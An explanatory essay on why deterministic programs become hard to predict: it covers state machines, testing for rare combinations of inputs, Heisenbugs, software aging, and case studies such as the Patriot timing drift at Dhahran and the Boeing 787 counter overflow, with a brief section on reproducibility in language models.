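# Why deterministic software becomes hard to predict over long runs

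## The difference between deterministic, reproducible and predictable software

The behaviour of deterministic software depends only on its starting state and inputs. Most conventional programs come close to this, because a processor carries out a given instruction on given data the same way each time and the code does not change between runs. Programs that run for months or serve millions of requests still fail in ways their developers did not foresee, although people often infer that anyone who has the code can know what the program will do. Part of the confusion comes from treating determinism, reproducibility and predictability as one property, when a program can have one of them and lack the others.

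### A program as a state machine

Computer scientists often describe a running program as a state machine. The state is everything the program has stored at a given moment that can affect what it does next. An input is anything that reaches the program from outside. A fixed rule, f, then gives each new state:

next state = f(current state, input)

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a wheel that clicks through a third of a turn every second unless someone stops it with a lever. The wheel has three positions and the lever two, so a table with six entries describes the machine completely. An outsider sees only a lamp, which lights when the wheel is in one of its positions.

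A slightly more realistic program prints numbered tickets for a hospital waiting room. It stores the last number it printed and the weekday on which it printed it. When a visitor presses the button, the program reads the clock. If the weekday matches the stored one, it adds 1 to the number. Otherwise it starts again at 1 and stores the new weekday.

| State before | Clock reading when the visitor presses the button | State after |
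|---|---|---|
| 41, Monday | Monday 23:59:59 | 42, Monday |
| 41, Monday | Tuesday 00:00:01 | 1, Tuesday |

The rule gives exactly one result for each row when the button press and the clock reading both count as inputs. Someone who counts only the button press sees the same program do two different things from the same state.

Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, build the same picture from single instructions. If x has the value A in memory, the instruction x ← x+1 changes it to A+1. Every other variable keeps its value, a condition they call crucial. If every instruction in a program has a defined effect of this kind, the starting memory and the sequence of inputs fix the contents of memory at every later stage. They call such a program "nominally deterministic", with "nominally" added because real machines can break the conditions.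 For example, processors develop intermittent faults, and the standard for the C programming language leaves the effect of some statements to the compiler, the program that translates C into machine code.

Their list of conditions also rules out databases and clocks, which the state-machine model does not require. If we treat the database as part of the state and clock readings as inputs, the program is deterministic again. But anyone who wants to repeat or predict the run then has to know what the database held and what the clock showed.

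### Where the three properties separate

The definitions are:

- A program is deterministic if the same starting state and the same inputs, in the same order and at the same times, always give the same behaviour.
- A program is reproducible if someone can in practice recreate the state and inputs of a run and get the same behaviour again.
- A program is predictable if someone can say in advance, from what they know, what a run will do.

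Determinism is a property of the program and the machine it runs on, while reproducibility and predictability also depend on which records people kept, what they know and how much time they have.

A busy server can be deterministic without being reproducible. The engineer nelhage, who spent years on infrastructure teams at the payments company Stripe, described trying to trace why individual servers had crashed. Thousands of processes might be exchanging messages with one server, and a crash could depend on the exact order in which those messages arrived, which concurrent execution made effectively random. The teams found a fair number of bugs but eventually wrote off many other failures as unsolved. Faulty hardware may have caused some of the crashes, but even when a server's code contains no randomness, engineers can't replay a crash that depended on message order if nobody recorded that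 order.

Logging the internal events of parallel software so that a run can be reproduced can add orders of magnitude more overhead than logging only its external inputs, according to *Efficient System-Enforced Deterministic Parallelism* (2010). The paper presents an alternative called Determinator, an experimental operating system that enforces determinism on whole groups of interacting processes. Even without parallelism, someone must record the source code, how it was compiled, the configuration and the inputs for each run, and be able to recreate them at will, according to *Linear Algebra with Disordered Sparse Matrices that have Spatial Structure*. The paper adds that the environment can still interfere, for instance when a disk fills up.

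A pseudo-random number generator is the standard example of a program that is reproducible but hard to predict. It always produces the same output from the same starting value, and testers rely on this. Its designers try to ensure that there is no shortcut to that output, so that working it out by hand from the meaning of each instruction takes far longer than running the generator. Ladkin and colleagues call this being "resource-constrainedly unpredictable". The qualification matters because someone who has the code, the starting value and a second computer can predict the output by running the generator early, while everyone else cannot.

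The reverse case is a process whose averages are predictable even though its individual outcomes are not. A guess at one throw of a fair die has a one in six chance of being right. Over 6,000 throws, the expected number of sixes is 1,000, with a standard deviation of √(6,000 × 1/6 × 5/6), or about 29, so the count will fall between roughly 943 and 1,057 about 95% of the time. Ladkin and colleagues point out that the die is itself deterministic for practical purposes. Spectators who filmed the release and sent the measurements to a computer could calculate which face would land on top.

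Statistics seem to apply to the failures of deterministic software, much as they do to throws of a die, although computer scientists sometimes encounter the view that determinism rules this out. Suppose a program always gives the right output on some inputs and always the wrong output on others. If users send it inputs with stable frequencies, the program will fail on a stable share of them, and an engineer can estimate that share without knowing which input comes next. The program is still deterministic, and the uncertainty comes from the inputs.

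### What "the code is fixed" leaves out

An early version of the dispute concerns the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century but never completed. Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything, and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Her remark is about originality, which is not quite the same as foresight. Turing quoted it in 1950, then turned to a variant of the objection that he considered better, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency".

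Turing said machines surprised him because he had not calculated enough to decide what to expect, or had calculated hurriedly, making assumptions such as equal voltages at two points and forgetting them by the end of the experiment. He also thought that people who deny machines can surprise us are assuming that all the consequences of a fact come to mind together with the fact. This argument is harder to dismiss than his own examples, which a defender of Lovelace could fairly say show only his carelessness. Someone who knows a program's code still has to work out what it will do, just as someone who knows the rules of chess still has to work out who wins from a given position.

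Turing did accept the inference in an idealised form. Given the initial state of a machine like the wheel, and its input signals, he wrote that it will seem always possible to predict every future state. That sentence already contains more than "the code is fixed". Written out for a real program, the inference needs at least these premises:

- Someone knows the program's current state.
- They know all the inputs to come, and when each will arrive.
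- Small errors in that knowledge stay small.
- They can work out the consequences sooner than the run itself produces them.

When people lack some of this, they usually rely on a substitute premise, that past runs can stand in for the missing knowledge.

Even with Turing's wheel, an observer may not know the state. The lamp is dark in two of the three positions, so someone who sees it dark can't tell whether the next click will light it, even if they know the whole table and that the lever is off. The Manchester computer of 1950 had, by Turing's count, about 2^165,000 possible states, which corresponds to some 20 kilobytes of storage. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory holds about 800,000 times as many binary digits. These numbers don't make prediction impossible, because a forecaster needs only the machine's current state, but with so much memory it is unlikely that anyone has inspected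 all of that state.

Engineering partly determines how much anyone can know about a program's inputs. In *Predictable Software*, Candea observes that programs generally behave as their users expect while inputs and available resources stay within expected ranges, and that most unplanned dependability failures begin with conditions nobody predicted. He suggests giving programs the environment they expect instead of hunting down every elusive bug. Ladkin and colleagues are less hopeful about large information systems. They advise assuming that, over all but the shortest periods, some part of the system or its surroundings has changed, and that we probably won't know which part or how.

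A small mistake about a program's state or inputs can make a forecast of its output wrong. Turing wrote that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later, but that small errors have no such effect in a machine that jumps between distinct states. He was right only about physical disturbances too slight to turn one state into another. Suppose a forecaster of the ticket program believes that a visitor pressed the button at 00:00:01 on Tuesday, when the true time was 23:59:59 on Monday. The forecast is ticket 1, but the machine prints 42. The forecast then runs one ahead for the whole of Tuesday and is correct again on Wednesday, when the count restarts. Many programs have no such reset, and Ladkin and colleagues give a one-line calculation in which an arbitrarily small difference in the starting value produces a completely different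 result after enough repetitions.

The reply to Turing's carelessness leaves out the time that prediction takes. Turing noted that a second computer could in principle do the predicting if it worked fast enough. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) conceded that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, sooner or later. But understanding it may take about as long as the machine's operation, or many years longer, and by then may be useless. In his example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and the owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. For some questions about programs, the difficulty is worse than slowness because no general method exists for answering them.

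The evidence is mixed on whether a program's past runs help predict its later ones. Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer an untried number. That program is an especially hard case, and ordinary software behaves more regularly. Garland, James and Bradley (2013), in *Determinism, Complexity, and Predictability in Computer Performance*, report that the memory and processor loads of some simple programs are easy to forecast, while those of more complex programs such as the compiler gcc are not. They conjecture that complexity can in practice make a forecasting model fail even though the computer is deterministic. Their forecasts are of the machine's workload, which is of little use in judging whether its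 answers are right.

Engineers still use software's past behaviour to predict what it will do, often because they have no better option. For systems that are too large or change too much to reason through, nelhage recommends adding measurements, releasing changes gradually and watching the error rates. A Google Chrome developer quoted by nelhage compared this kind of work to discovering properties of the natural world.

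### Faults and failures

A fault is a defect in a program, and a failure is wrong behaviour that a user or another system can observe. The ticket program has a fault that is easy to miss, even though the program fits into a few sentences. It stores the weekday instead of the date. If the waiting room closes after ticket 41 on a Monday and the next visitor comes the following Monday, the stored weekday matches the clock and the machine prints 42 when it should print 1. The fault causes no failure as long as someone takes a ticket on at least one other day of each week.

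In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call a fault dormant until it causes an error, and active when it does. They define an error as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, though many errors never have an effect outside the system. Their definition of a fault includes causes outside the system as well as defects in the code. They also recognize that a program can meet its specification and still fail, because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

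Confusing determinism with correctness can do serious harm. Ladkin and colleagues cite Horizon, the British Post Office's branch computer system. For many years the Post Office apparently assumed that if a postmaster got a wrong result from Horizon, the postmaster must be to blame. This assumption contributed to what some have described as the largest miscarriage of justice in British legal history.

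### The vocabulary of language models

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called the temperature controls how much the picks vary. The software divides the model's score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it chooses an action such as running a command, receives the result and continues.

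This fits the state-machine model, with the text so far as part of the state and the random numbers used to pick each token as inputs. Temperature 0 removes those random numbers, so identical requests should give identical answers. In practice the answers still vary, although *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that engineers can remove much of the variation with suitable low-level code and infrastructure. For agents, *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) counts a run as reproducible only if its full record exactly matches the most common record in its group. A run fails if one token in the agent's written plan differs, even if every action was the same. The study scores correctness separately, because an agent can repeat the same wrong answer every time, or reach the right one by a different route on each run.

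## Rare combinations of inputs that tests miss

A test shows how a program handles the inputs the tester chose. Anyone who uses it to predict later behaviour assumes that users will send inputs similar to those in every way that matters. For most programs, testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and the faults they miss tend to need several unusual conditions at once.

### How combinations multiply

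A program with one on/off setting has two configurations, and each further setting doubles the number. Thirty settings give 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, configurations. Testing 1,000 configurations a second would take about twelve days for thirty settings and 35 years for forty. The number of combinations grows faster when inputs have more than two possible values. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) describes a device with 20 inputs that each have 10 possible values. It has 10^20 combinations, and most budgets cover only a few hundred tests.

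A fault usually depends on only a few of the inputs. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives the example of a program that checks whether the pressure is below 10 and, only if it is, whether the volume is above 300. The faulty code runs only when both conditions hold, and the program then fails whatever its other inputs are. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) cites a similar fault in a real medical device, which failed when its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and its total flow was below 2.2 litres a minute.

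Suppose testers run 200 tests with random values on a device with 20 inputs. The more inputs that must each have one particular value to trigger a fault, the less likely these tests are to find it.

| Inputs that must have a particular value | Share of random tests that trigger the fault | Chance that all 200 tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | less than 1 in a billion |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 13% |
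| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 82% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 98% |

If the device started with 100 faults of each kind and its developers fixed every fault that appeared, they could expect about 13 two-input faults, 82 three-input faults and 98 four-input faults to remain, but no one-input faults. Users also run into the common failures first, so this filtering continues after release. In their 2010 guide, Kuhn and colleagues also suggest that testing and use leave behind failures that need more variables to interact.

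### How many conditions real failures need

Nobody had studied how many conditions it takes to trigger real failures before the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up the question in 1999. Its researchers and their collaborators went through failure reports and counted the conditions that had to hold for each failure. The table gives Kuhn and colleagues' figures for the cumulative share of failures by number of conditions.

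| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 or fewer | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

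The medical figures come from 15 years of product recalls, and the NASA figures from 329 error reports on a scientific data system still in development. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) lists the four conditions needed for the most complicated medical failure: the device had given a demand dose, 31 days had elapsed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, the upper limit of six has since held across thousands of failure reports.

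The medical count may well leave out the failures that investigators found hardest to diagnose, because only 109 of the 342 recalls contained enough detail to include. The browser and server counts probably err the other way, because the researchers made conservative assumptions when a report didn't make clear whether a condition mattered.

The evidence is mixed on whether testing leaves complicated faults behind. Customers were already using the network security products, and only 17% of those failures needed a single condition. But the medical devices were also in use, and their failures were simpler than those of the unfinished NASA system. In 2004 Kuhn and colleagues concluded that it isn't safe to assume failures in released products always come from rare combinations. These comparisons can't show how testing changes the faults in any one program, because they cover different kinds of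 software with unknown amounts of testing. In *Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (1995), Chillarege and Bassin followed a single large operating system product for two years after its release and found that the mix of conditions that triggered its faults changed over time.

Even a single condition can cause a failure that tests miss if nobody tries it. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's, which made a numerical conversion fail. On the warship USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field caused a division by zero that crashed the local network and disabled the ship.

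### One request in a billion

Failures can be very rare even when a fault needs only a few conditions to trigger it. Suppose a request to an online service triggers a fault only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one request in a thousand. The fault then affects one request in a billion.

If one request in a billion triggers a failure, a team that tests the service with realistic traffic at 100 requests a second is unlikely to see it. The team sends 8.64 million requests in a day, which gives it about a 0.86% chance of seeing the failure that day, and it would need almost 116 days to send a billion. Once the service handles a million requests a second, it processes a billion every 1,000 seconds. The same fault then causes a failure about every 17 minutes, or 86 times a day, even though the code hasn't changed.

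Multiplying the three rates assumes the conditions are independent. Customers who switch on one unusual feature may be more likely to switch on another. In the extreme case, where every request that meets one condition also meets the other two, the failure rate is one in a thousand.

Growth also exposes a program to new kinds of input. Kuhn and colleagues note that when use of a large application jumps, components that have worked for months often start to show errors. New customers may have account records with an odd combination of values, or someone may have installed the application on a different platform. The earlier inputs did not represent these conditions well, so longer testing with the same mix might not have helped.

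Faults within one program can also differ greatly in how often they cause failures. Adams studied this at IBM in 1984 and found that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance comes from the fixes for a relatively small number of faults, which cause failures often and are found early by users. Citing Adams, Gray writes in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985) that most bugs have a very slim chance of "rediscovery".

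Suppose a program has 1,000 faults, of which 10 each cause one failure a year on a typical machine and 990 each cause one failure in 1,000 years. The 10 common faults produce 10 failures a year and the 990 rare ones produce 0.99, so 1% of the faults cause 91% of the failures. After the developers fix the 10 common faults, a customer with one machine sees about one failure a year, almost always from a fault that the customer will see only once. Fixing any one of the remaining faults would spare that customer one failure in 1,000 years, which may not justify the risk of introducing a new fault. But a vendor with 10,000 such machines in use would still face about 27 failures a day.

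### Bohrbugs, Heisenbugs and Mandelbugs

Gray was writing about the fault-tolerant computers of a company called Tandem, and wanted to know whether a failed operation would succeed if the system simply tried it again. He divided software faults into two kinds:

- A Bohrbug is solid, like the Bohr model of the atom. The operation fails every time someone retries it.
- A Heisenbug tends to go away when someone looks for it. The name refers to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because the search itself may disturb the conditions that caused the failure.

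Gray conjectured that most faults in mature software are Heisenbugs, which may not cause a failure again when the operation is retried. Design reviews, trial releases and months of use remove most of the faults that cause a failure on every retry. The remaining faults typically involve strange hardware behaviour, limits such as full storage, or race conditions, which cause failures only under some orderings of concurrent steps.

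Gray's evidence came from the error logs of one program, the spooler, on several dozen systems. When one of the spooler's processes detected a fault, it stopped and left a partner process to retry the operation. Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug if the partner failed too, and he found one Bohrbug among 132 faults. That is a small sample from a single program, and Gray wanted better numbers. He also cites a study of an IBM operating system whose recovery routines kept the system running in 76% of cases, which suggests that a much larger share of faults there persisted after a retry.

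A retry can succeed even if the program is deterministic, because the second attempt starts from a different state or receives different inputs. Gray describes a design in which two processors execute the same instructions in lockstep. This protects against the failure of one processor, but if the program has a fault, both copies reach it together and fail in the same way. His preferred design undoes the unfinished work and starts again in a backup process, where conditions are slightly different. A Heisenbug can therefore occur without any randomness, as long as it depends on something that the retry doesn't restore.

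Grottke and Trivedi later used the term Mandelbug for a broader class of faults whose causes are so complex that the failures look irregular. *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software* (Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi, 2010) describes Bohrbugs as easy to isolate and remove during testing, whereas Mandelbugs "appear to behave chaotically". It adds that engineers may not have to correct a Mandelbug if a simple retry works. Mandelbugs include faults related to software aging, in which a program fails more often or performs worse the longer it runs.

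Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016), in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors*, relate a bug's type to the number of factors that must interact to trigger it. In their terms, a Bohrbug involves only direct factors, such as the values a user enters, while a Mandelbug involves at least one indirect factor, such as the timing of an operation or the behaviour of other software on the machine. Their analysis suggests that Mandelbugs need more factors to interact. They expect systematic testing of combinations to find Mandelbugs too, provided the indirect factors are present during the test. That is hard to ensure, because testers often don't know which indirect factors matter.

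### Failures in five distributed systems

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) give reasons for more optimism about reproducing the failures of mature software than Gray's result might suggest. They studied a random sample of 198 severe failures that users had reported in Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis, five systems that spread data or computation across many machines. They examined the reports, logs and code for each failure and reproduced 73 of them.

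Most failures (77%) needed more than one input event, such as a user's request, a configuration change or the loss of contact with a machine. But 90% needed no more than three events. The failures had typically occurred on large clusters, yet 98% needed no more than three machines. One exception was a Redis failure that needed more than 1,024 clients to connect, which exceeded the operating system's limit.

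A failure in HDFS, a file system that keeps copies of each block of data on several machines, shows how ordinary the events can be:

1. A user uploads a block while only one storage machine is running. The coordinating machine labels it version 100 and lists it as needing another copy.
2. The user adds data to the block. The storage machine changes the label to 101, but the coordinator's list still has 100.
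3. An operator starts a second storage machine. The coordinator asks the first machine to copy version 100 across, and the first machine refuses because it holds version 101.

The first machine keeps rejecting the request, so the block never gets its second copy and a disk failure could destroy the data. Uploading, appending and adding a machine are routine, and each works on its own. Their order matters, because the copy would presumably have succeeded if the operator had started the second machine before the user appended data. Yuan and colleagues found that order mattered in 88% of the failures that needed several events.

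Yuan and colleagues classified 74% of the failures as deterministic, meaning that the right sequence of inputs is guaranteed to produce them. This and Gray's finding that 131 of 132 faults went away on a retry can both be true, because the two studies used different tests. Gray looked at whether an operation failed again when another process repeated it, while Yuan and colleagues looked at whether someone who knew the whole sequence of events could make the failure happen. A failure that needs three events in order may disappear when a process repeats only the last one, then return whenever a developer replays all three. The HDFS failure is a Bohrbug by either standard, since every repeated request is refused in the same way.

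The 74% figure is probably too high for failures in general, because Yuan and colleagues chose only failures that developers had confirmed and resolved with a patch or a configuration change. This excluded crashes that nobody could explain, like those that nelhage's teams at Stripe wrote off.

The study also suggests one reason why failures get past testing. Of the 48 failures that affected all or most users, 92% occurred because the software mishandled a non-fatal error it had already detected. Error-handling code runs only after something else has gone wrong, so a test that never causes the error never runs that code. In 35% of the 48 failures, the error handler shut down the whole cluster in response to an overly general error, contained a note such as "TODO", or did nothing except perhaps write to a log. Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests of the error-handling code could have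 exposed the faults behind 58% of the 48 failures.

### Searching for small combinations

Testers may wait months for a one-in-a-billion combination to turn up in realistic traffic. If the combination involves only a few inputs, they can construct it instead. The usual tool is a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of a chosen number of inputs appears at least once. With three on/off switches, four tests cover every pair of settings:

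| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four possibilities: off-off, off-on, on-off and on-on. The saving over testing all eight configurations is modest here but grows quickly with the number of switches. A program with 34 switches has about 17 billion configurations, and Kuhn and colleagues report that 33 tests cover every combination of any three switches. So few tests are enough because each one sets all 34 switches and therefore covers 5,984 three-switch combinations. Testers could use the same 33 tests for the program with 30 settings by ignoring four of the columns.

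The number of tests needed to cover every combination of t inputs grows roughly in proportion to v^t × log n, where n is the total number of inputs and v is the number of values each can take. Larger combinations therefore add far more tests than extra inputs do. For the device with 20 inputs and 10 values each, 180 tests cover every pair, but covering every combination of four inputs may take about 20,000.

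Kuhn and colleagues report a comparison across ten commercial projects, and its results suggest that the method helps in practice. In each project, one small team chose tests in its usual way and another used a tool that covered all pairs. The teams using the tool found 2.4 times as many defects per hour and 13% more defects in total. Justin Hunter, a co-author who ran the comparison, founded a company that sells such tools, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

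NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes tests of all four- to six-factor combinations as "effectively exhaustive", though not guaranteed to find every defect. Testers still have to know the correct output for each test. They also have to choose a few representative values for each continuous quantity, and may miss a fault that occurs only between those values.

The order of events is harder to cover. Kuhn and colleagues warned in 2004 that the method may be less effective for software whose behaviour depends on event sequences, and most of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied depended on such sequences. If a system can receive 100 kinds of event, there are 970,200 possible sequences of three different events. A computer could run that many short tests, but an event often has to meet a specific requirement, such as writing to one particular block of data.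 Yuan and colleagues point out that this makes the number of possibilities immensely large.

Testers can sometimes create a condition that would otherwise take a long run to appear. HBase, for example, normally splits a table only when it grows past a certain size, but a tester can force the split on a small table. Testers of the pump could likewise set its day counter to 31 without waiting a month, but they would first have to realise that the number of elapsed days affects its behaviour.

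## State that builds up while a program runs

The pump's count of elapsed days is part of its state, and it changes even when nobody touches the controls. Many programs hold state like this that grows or drifts as they run. Someone who knows the code and the next input can still predict the wrong output if they don't know how long ago the program started.

### Two meanings of software aging

A program that suffers from software aging fails more often or performs worse the longer it runs, even though its code stays the same. *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* (Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, 2000) attributes aging to error conditions that accumulate with time, load or both. It cites telephone billing software that eventually crashed or stopped responding, and switching software that gradually slowed down. The usual remedy is to restart the program before it fails.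 Huang, Kintala and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories named this rejuvenation in *Software rejuvenation* (1995).

In 1994 David Parnas used "software aging" in a different sense, to mean the decline of a program over years as its users' needs change and its developers' modifications pile up. *Adaptive Detection of Software Aging under Workload Shift* (2025) combines both meanings in one definition, but the two problems need different remedies. A restart gives a clean start to a program that has run out of memory, but it doesn't fix a payroll program that still applies last year's tax rates, because that problem is in the code and its surroundings. From here on, "aging" refers only to problems that build up while a program runs.

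### What accumulates

A memory leak occurs when a program reserves memory for a task and never frees it. Suppose a server leaks 200 bytes per request and handles 100 requests a second. It loses about 1.7 gigabytes a day, so a machine with 16 gigabytes free runs out after about nine days. If the developers install a new version every week, each installation restarts the server before memory runs out. The server can run this way for months, then crash the first time the team goes two weeks without a release.

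Languages such as Python and JavaScript reclaim memory automatically, but only when no part of the program still refers to it. They therefore can't free entries that a growing table still holds. *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2026) reports such tables in web services written by language models. Two versions of a credit card service stored each new pair of phone and card numbers in memory, with no size limit and no way to remove old entries. An AI agent's text record grows in a similar way as the agent adds each action and result.

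Files can also build up on disk. One of the services turned uploaded images into an animated GIF and deleted the uploads after sending the result. If the conversion failed, the code returned an error message without deleting the uploads. A test that checks only the reply would pass, since the user gets a correct GIF or a correct error message.

Programs can also run short of resources that they have in plentiful supply overall:

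- Fragmentation leaves free memory in pieces that are too small to use. If a program fills ten adjacent one-megabyte blocks and then frees every second one, it has five megabytes free but can't store a two-megabyte image in one piece.
- A lock gives one process at a time the use of a file or record. If a process takes a lock and then leaves through an error path that doesn't release it, every other process that needs the record waits.
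- An operating system limits how many files a program can have open. With a limit of 1,024, a program that forgets to close one file in every 10,000 requests reaches it after about ten million requests.

Rounding errors and counters can cause problems even when a program's memory use doesn't grow. A rounding error too small to notice at first can grow with running time, and a counter can reach the largest number it can hold.

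### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a US Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office's report to Congress, traces the failure to a timing error that grew for as long as the system stayed on, and the battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

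Patriot's designers built it to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. They expected a battery to operate for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the Army generally kept batteries in permanent positions and used them against Scuds, which flew at about 3,750 miles an hour.

When the radar detected an object that looked like a Scud, the software used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate the area where it should appear next, called the range gate. The system then processed radar data only from inside the range gate, and finding the object there confirmed that it was a Scud. If the software put the range gate in the wrong place, the system discarded the data that showed the missile.

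The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by 0.1, which has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out from the size of the errors that the computer had cut the number off after 23 binary digits:

0.00011001100110011001100

This is less than 0.1 by 0.1 × 2^-20, so the computer lost about 9.5 × 10^-8 seconds for each tick of the clock. In 100 hours the clock ticks 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3.6 million times. The total loss is:

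3,600,000 × 9.54 × 10^-8 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

The count itself was exact. The error came from the conversion, and it grew in proportion to the count. GAO gives these figures:

| Hours of continuous running | Error in calculated time (seconds) | Approximate shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
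| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After 8 hours, the shift was 20% of the range gate. After about 20 hours it reached 50%, and the system could no longer track a Scud. By 100 hours it was about 250%.

Some of the published figures contain mistakes. An online transcription of the GAO report gives the error at 8 hours as 0.0025 seconds instead of the printed report's 0.0275. In the printed report, the calculated time at 100 hours ends in .6667, but it should end in .6567, because 360,000 seconds minus 0.3433 is 359,999.6567. The shifts in metres also imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second, or nearly 4,500 miles an hour, while GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour. At GAO's speed, the shift at 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still more than four times the shift at which the system lost its target.

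A clock that runs slow by one part in a million doesn't fully explain the failure, as Skeel points out. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are slightly too small, subtracting one from the other removes almost all of the error. Take two pulses one second apart, after 100 hours of running:

| How the software converts the two times | Calculated time between pulses |
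|---|---|
| Both with the inaccurate 0.1 | 0.999999 seconds |
| Earlier time inaccurately, later time accurately | 1.3433 seconds |

In the first case the error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves less than two millimetres. The second case arose because programmers had modified the software to cope with fast missiles. They added a more accurate conversion routine but didn't call it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The software then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the error no longer cancelled, and the system was less safe than if every conversion had been left inaccurate.

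The failure involved both kinds of aging. The drift depended on how long the battery had been on, but it became dangerous only after the Army gave the system a new task and programmers changed old code to suit it.

The Army learned of the drift two weeks before the attack:

- On 11 February, the office responsible for Patriot's software received Israeli data that showed the 20% shift after 8 hours.
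- On 16 February, the office released a version that compensated for the error.
- On 21 February, it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but didn't say how long that was.
- On 25 February, the Scud hit the barracks.
- On 26 February, the new software reached Dhahran.

Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so restarting every few hours would have kept the shift small. GAO found that officials hadn't used the Israeli data to calculate when the system would stop working, although the calculation is short. If the shift is 20% after 8 hours and grows steadily, it reaches 50% after 20 hours. The officials assumed that the Israeli case was unusual and that other users weren't running their systems for 8 hours or more at a time.

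The drift was deterministic, and anyone who knew about the faulty conversion and how long the battery had been running could have calculated it to a fraction of a millisecond. The officials did not know the system's state. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders had decided against using portable ones for fear that one might shut the system down. The Army's explanation is convincing because GAO checked it against the program's instructions, but GAO had no recording of the run itself. Even a correct range gate might not have saved the barracks, since Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriot missiles could hit Scuds at all.

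### Counters that run out

Unlike the Patriot error, which grew gradually and could have served as a warning, a counter overflow has no effect on the program until the counter passes its maximum value.

A counter stored in 32 binary digits can take 2^32 different values. If half of them stand for negative numbers, the highest value is 2,147,483,647, and on many machines adding 1 to that gives −2,147,483,648. The running time at which this happens depends only on the size of the counter and the length of a tick:

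| Counter | Calculation | Time until overflow |
|---|---|---|
| 2^31 hundredths of a second | 2,147,483,648 ÷ 100 ÷ 86,400 | 248.55 days |
| 2^32 milliseconds | 4,294,967,296 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 86,400 | 49.7 days |
| 2^64 milliseconds | about 1.8 × 10^19 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 86,400 | about 585 million years |

The first figure matches a fault in the Boeing 787. In a directive published in the Federal Register (2015), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that a counter in the aircraft's generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. The affected control unit then switches to a failsafe mode, and its generator stops supplying power. The directive doesn't say how often the counter increments, but once every hundredth of a second fits the figure almost exactly.

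The aircraft has four main control units, one for each engine-mounted generator. If a loose wire disabled one unit, the other three could keep working. But if a crew powered up all four at the same time, their counters would hold the same value and overflow together. The aircraft would then lose all its alternating current, whatever the phase of flight, and the FAA judged that the pilots could lose control. Gray's two processors in lockstep could also fail together in this way.

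Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing. The FAA ordered airlines to switch off the power completely at least every 120 days, which it estimated would take one hour and cost $85 per aircraft. The interval allows for one missed power-off, since the next would come at 240 days, still before the overflow. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the repeated power-offs with new software for the control units.

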